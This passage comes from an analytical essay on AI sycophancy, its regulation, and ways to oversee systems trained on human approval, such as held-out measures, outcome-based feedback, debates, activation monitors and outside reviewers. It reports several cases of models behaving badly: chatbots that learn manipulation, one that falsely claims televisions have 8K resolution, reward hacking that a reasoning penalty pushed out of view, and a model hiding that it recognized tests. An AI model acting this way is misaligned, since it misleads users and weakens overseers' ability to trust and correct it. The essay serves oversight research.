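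The ban applies if distorting people's behavior is the system's objective *or its effect*, although the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have meant to manipulate. The preamble states that the company need not have intended significant harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines add that a system can learn manipulative techniques that nobody intended, including through training on human feedback. On that reading, a company could break the law by rewarding its chatbot for winning approval and failing to notice that it had learned to manipulate people.

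The guidelines don't bind courts, and the requirement of significant harm excludes most flattery, so a chatbot can legally overpraise a poem. A chatbot that talks a sick person out of treatment might break the law, but a regulator would still have to show that it had used a manipulative technique and had not just made a mistake.

The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks their services create, including risks to mental health from the design of their recommender systems, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. These duties apply without anyone having to prove manipulation. In 2024, the European Commission used the law against TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching and liking videos. TikTok withdrew the rewards program from the EU and made a binding commitment not to bring it back.

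In February 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's main app also broke the law, because of its infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night, and suggested that the company might have to change the app's basic design. TikTok called the findings false. The company has a chance to respond, and the preliminary finding is not a ruling that it broke the law. The finding covers both infinite scroll and the recommender, the kinds of feature that Gonzalez Rogers had shielded from product design claims.

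### State laws on companion chatbots

American states have begun to regulate chatbots that act as friends or partners. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules. It also requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, and it lets people injured by a violation sue.

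These reminders address the possible misunderstanding that the chatbot is human. They do little about the chatbot's agreement with users, which swayed participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments just as much when they thought it came from an AI as when they thought it came from a person. An earlier draft of SB 243 addressed engagement more directly by requiring companies to take steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, the method that makes slot machines absorbing. The legislature removed that provision before passing the bill.

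Washington's 2026 law, which takes effect in January 2027, comes closer to regulating sycophancy. It requires companies to guard against manipulative engagement techniques with minors, such as excessive praise meant to create an attachment or prolong use. Companies will probably dispute what counts as excessive and whether praise that emerged from training was "meant" to have either effect.

### Content, design or training objective

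In the United States, Section 230 and the First Amendment make it risky to sue over content, so plaintiffs sue over design. Courts are most willing to accept claims about features that a jury can see, such as autoplay, and least willing to accept claims about ranking. Plaintiffs usually use the training objective only as evidence. An internal memo about retention can help prove that a company knew what it was doing, but none of the laws and rulings described here forbids training a product on approval or engagement.

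There are good reasons for this caution. A training signal is several steps away from any injury, and the same signal can improve a product in one respect and make it worse in another. A ban on learning from users' ratings would also stop developers from learning that an answer was useless. Visible features are easier than training signals to describe in a statute and for an inspector to check.

A company can obey a rule about features and keep the objective that made those features attractive to it. If autoplay is illegal, a ranker trained to maximize viewing time will still favor whatever else keeps people watching. With a chatbot, there may be no feature to remove. The European approach of looking at effects avoids this problem because it applies whether the harm came from a button or from trained behavior. But somebody then has to detect the effect, and users are often badly placed to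 do it.

Regulating the objective directly would also leave a gap. OpenAI trained HH partly on users' ratings and chose it because of its A/B test results. A law about training signals would have covered the ratings but not the A/B test, although both selected for what users liked.

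## How to oversee a system that was trained on its overseers' approval

Company test teams, regulators and others who check whether a system behaves well usually begin by asking people what they think of its output. If developers trained the system on people's approval, that approval is weaker evidence of quality than it would be for a hammer, because people would probably like the output whether or not it was any good. Complaints are still informative, because something has probably gone badly wrong when people dislike answers from a system trained to please them.

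### What another judge adds

In the earlier selection example, a developer kept the highest-scoring of 100 answers. When appeal unrelated to quality strongly affected the scores, the winning answer had 1.12 points of quality and 4.49 points of that appeal.

Suppose the developer asks a new judge to rate the winner, and this judge shares half of the original judges' bias. If the original judges overrate an answer by 4 points, the new judge overrates it by 2, give or take some individual error. The new judge will therefore overrate the winner by about 2.24 points on average and score it at about 3.36, three times its real quality. Most of that score comes from the bias that the judges share, but the developer may take it as confirmation that the winner is good.

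Hiring a thousand people like the new judge wouldn't help. Their individual errors would cancel out, but their shared bias would remain, and their average would settle at 3.36. A single judge who shared none of the bias would be right on average, though perhaps far off on any one answer. A company that wants to check a medical chatbot therefore gains more by asking a few pharmacists than by asking thousands of extra patients.

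Another AI model is a cheap judge, but it may have much the same blind spots as the system it judges. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the dangers of the company's models and includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of part of that assessment. Claude may well find gaps in the argument, but it is hard to tell how far its blind spots differ from those of the models under review.

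### Measures that training never uses

A judge with different blind spots remains a good check only while the developer doesn't select for that judge's approval too. Suppose judges A and B make large errors (a spread of 2) that are unrelated to quality or to each other. The developer can select the best of 100 answers by A's score alone or by the average of both scores.

| Selection by | Quality of the winner | A overrates it by | B overrates it by |
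|---|---|---|---|
| A's score | 1.12 | 4.49 | 0 |
| Average of A and B | 1.45 | 2.90 | 2.90 |

Using both judges in training produces a better answer, but the developer no longer has a judge who can measure how good it is. A developer who keeps one judge out of training gives up some improvement to find out how good the product is.

Useful measures include fact-checks by experts, interviews with users months later, and counts of how often a chatbot tells each side of the same dispute that they did nothing wrong. The developer records the results but doesn't use them to reward the model.

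Even then, a team can end up training models to pass the test. If a faulty model has a 10 percent chance of passing by luck, a team that keeps retraining and retesting has about a 65 percent chance of getting a faulty one through within ten tries. The sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised to add before launches will be weaker evidence if staff adjust each model until it passes.

Training on material that resembles the tests is another risk. Williams and colleagues found that the safety examples they added to training improved their chatbot's behavior more on tests than with users, and they warn that this could give developers a false sense of security.

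Developers might also find the source of a bad trait before they finish the model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Developers might use it to decide whether to reduce flattery by changing the weight on users' ratings or by changing something else. But someone has to think of the trait and recognize it, which is hardest for errors that people overlook.

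### Feedback after the consequences are known

A person who rates shopping advice before the purchase arrives is partly predicting how it will turn out, and the advice has influenced that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting the rating after the person knows the outcome.

The researchers simulated both the customers and the consequences, because waiting for real outcomes would be slow and exposing people to the results of bad advice could be unethical. A language model played a customer who questioned the chatbot and decided what to buy. Before judging the chatbot's service, the model was shown how the purchase had turned out, for example that the television lacked the resolution the customer needed. The chatbot's statements did not affect the simulated outcome, so the chatbot gained nothing by making a television sound better than it was.

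The chatbot could see a table of prices and features that was hidden from the customer. When the researchers trained it on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose while the real benefit to them fell. In one case, this version claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The version trained on ratings given after the outcome said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

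The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable product's.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Users' rating before they knew the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
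| Users' rating afterward (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Users who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, although the average user of the one trained on immediate ratings would have done better to buy nothing. First ratings of that chatbot had no detectable relationship to how much it had helped users, while higher first ratings of the other chatbot did go with greater benefit. Changing when the training feedback was collected therefore made users' first impressions informative again, which the neutral tool argument requires.

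Some of the improvement carried over to tasks other than shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, the average score rose from 0.44 before this training to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings left it at 0.43. A measure of sycophancy, on which lower is better, fell only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667.

Shopping is an easy case because a buyer soon learns whether a television has the right resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with many stages will need more elaborate simulations. Career advice may take years to prove good or bad, and it is hard to imagine a trustworthy simulation of a marriage.

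Feedback can also come too soon after the decision. The simulated transplant patient who skipped a medicine felt wonderful that day, so a rating then would still reward the chatbot for encouraging the risk.

Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the simulated outcomes do little harm, because the chatbot has no reason to distort them. That claim seems slightly too strong. If the simulation wrongly predicts that extended warranties always pay off, training will still favor chatbots that recommend warranties, even though the chatbot can't gain by deceiving customers about them.

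### Critiques and debates

People often recognize an error more easily than they find it. The person who approved the faulty leap-year program would have changed their mind within seconds if someone had suggested trying 1900. A developer can therefore have another model list an answer's possible faults before a rater scores it. The developer can also set up a debate, in which two models defend opposing answers and criticize each other's arguments, and the rater decides which answer is right.

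Both methods take more of the raters' time, and training can also shape the help itself to win their approval. If developers reward a critic whenever raters find its objections convincing, it may learn to raise plausible objections to good answers.

The persuasion experiments give some reason to worry about debates, since listeners were poor at noticing false claims. However, nobody in those conversations had the job of exposing false claims. An opponent who did this well might remove much of the advantage of making them, provided the rater could follow the exchange.

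Better-equipped raters reduce the number of errors, but they don't restore the user's ability to catch the rest. If doctors rated a system's medical answers, for example, patients would still be unable to spot the remaining errors. Using such raters may still be worthwhile, since a patient is better off with a few errors they can't see than with many obvious ones. But the company then bears more responsibility when an error gets through.

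### Rewards that don't depend on anyone's opinion

For some tasks, developers can do without raters. A computer can run a program on test cases, compare the result of a calculation with the right answer or check every step of a formal proof. Wen's team had good results when it rewarded correctness directly.

Automatic tests have blind spots too, though these may differ from the user's. Writing tests that cover unusual cases takes skilled work, and a careless test can repeat the checks users would have made, as the two simple tests did in the same team's programming task.

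Advice is much harder to test automatically than factual claims. A developer can check whether two medicines interact or whether the figures in a bakery's business plan add up, but nobody can write a test for whether a woman should forgive her brother, because the answer depends on what she values and on facts that only the two of them know. A chatbot can also flatter someone through what it emphasizes and leaves out, even when every checkable sentence is true. If developers use automatic tests for facts and ratings for everything else, approval will most influence the advice that users find hardest to check.

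### Weaker selection

A developer who distrusts a signal can optimize it less, by stopping training early or by increasing the penalty for straying from the starting model. In the selection example, the developer could keep the best of 10 answers instead of the best of 100. When appeal is strong and opposed to quality, choosing from fewer answers raises the winner's quality from −0.89 to −0.54. When appeal is mild and unrelated to quality, it lowers the winner's quality from 1.77 to 1.09, because the developer makes less use of a good signal.

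Weaker selection therefore reduces the possible harm when developers don't know which case they face, but it doesn't correct a bad signal. When more appealing answers tend to be worse, any amount of selection does harm, and choosing an answer at random is the best policy. Williams and colleagues found that harmful ways of winning approval sometimes appeared after very little optimization, so a mild limit on optimization may not prevent them.

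When quality peaks partway through training, the developer would like to stop there. But the score doesn't show the peak, so the developer has to find it with a measure that isn't used in training.

Staying close to the starting model also preserves that model's faults, including any sycophancy it had before preference training began.

### Asking people what they want beforehand

A developer can ask users about their preferences in advance instead of inferring them from reactions. Someone might tell a chatbot to begin with the strongest objection to any plan they propose. They make this choice before they see an answer, so a flattering answer can't have influenced it. The experiments in which X users set the weight of different values in their feeds worked similarly.

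In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for personalization partly because ordinary training averages the preferences of people who want different things. If 60 percent of raters like direct answers and 40 percent like careful qualifications, the model learns to be direct with everyone. Gârbacea suggests that systems could use people's stated preferences and ask clarifying questions when those preferences are unclear. Personalized models did 15 to 30 percent better on one benchmark. This is evidence that models can adapt to individuals, but not that individuals benefit.

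The essay also recommends that systems learn continually from engagement, edits and ratings, which would bring back much of the original problem. A system with a long record of one person's reactions has more data on what that person falls for. Gârbacea recognizes the risk of psychological manipulation and proposes safety limits that no personal setting could override. Such limits would work better against harms that are easy to describe, such as encouraging drug use, than against a habit of agreeing slightly too often.

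Considered preferences also can't replace checking the facts. A user can ask a chatbot to correct every mistake they make, but they won't know about the ones it doesn't correct.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of trouble. If nobody rewards or punishes a model for this reasoning, training is less likely to make it look good, so it is a useful check, like any other measure kept out of training.

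Google accidentally tested what happens otherwise. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, such as satisfying a test without doing the task. The run was small and not part of any model Google released, according to the company's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

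During the run, words connected with such shortcuts became 61 percent rarer in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that Google associates with shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If the solutions' features fairly indicate how many shortcuts there were, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end. An overseer who relied on the model's reasoning would have missed about 11 of the original 100 and about 46 of the later 126. An overseer who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

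Google also examined a comparable run in which the process that applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is decent evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The size of the effect could easily differ in a larger model. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

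Leaving the reasoning alone doesn't make it reliable, however. Williams and colleagues gave their trained chatbots a private space to reason, and found that the reasoning was often distorted to justify whatever training had rewarded. An overseer who read it might find a sincere-sounding argument for bad advice instead of an admission.

### Monitors that read internal activity

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, expects written reasoning to become less useful to overseers because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team therefore wants monitors that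 inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works.

One way to make these numbers readable is to translate them into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One describes a set of activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

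This method suits the problem because the training signal doesn't include anyone's approval of the descriptions. A description that sounds convincing but leaves out what mattered will produce a poor reconstruction. But the signal also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or clear to a human reader, so the researchers had to check their findings with other methods.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. An overseer needs to know this, because good behavior during a test is weaker evidence if the model recognizes the test. The descriptions also revealed the model's inferences about users, such as their gender or occupation. An auditor might use the descriptions to look for a chatbot that treats certain users as easy to please, though gullibility is probably harder to identify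 than an occupation.

Anthropic already bases some of its product monitors on tools of this kind. According to Lindsey, they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. They could also lose their value the way written reasoning did at Google. If a developer trained a model until the monitor stopped raising alarms, the training might remove only the problems the monitor could detect.

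### Reviewers from outside the company

A company's staff may choose good measures and still have reasons to read the results generously. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has reviewed some of Anthropic's safety claims. Its reviews concern catastrophic risks, not flattery, but they give an idea of what outside reviewers can learn.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods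 would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

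METR had much more access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could freely state its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, much as METR would have had to trust Anthropic's without that access.

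In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

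The concern about social ties is reasonable, since people who share friends and an outlook may also share blind spots. But METR has publicly criticized Anthropic since Gyges wrote, both in October and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). There, METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. These criticisms don't answer the objection about authority, because METR's access still depends on Anthropic's consent, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor for an unwelcome finding.
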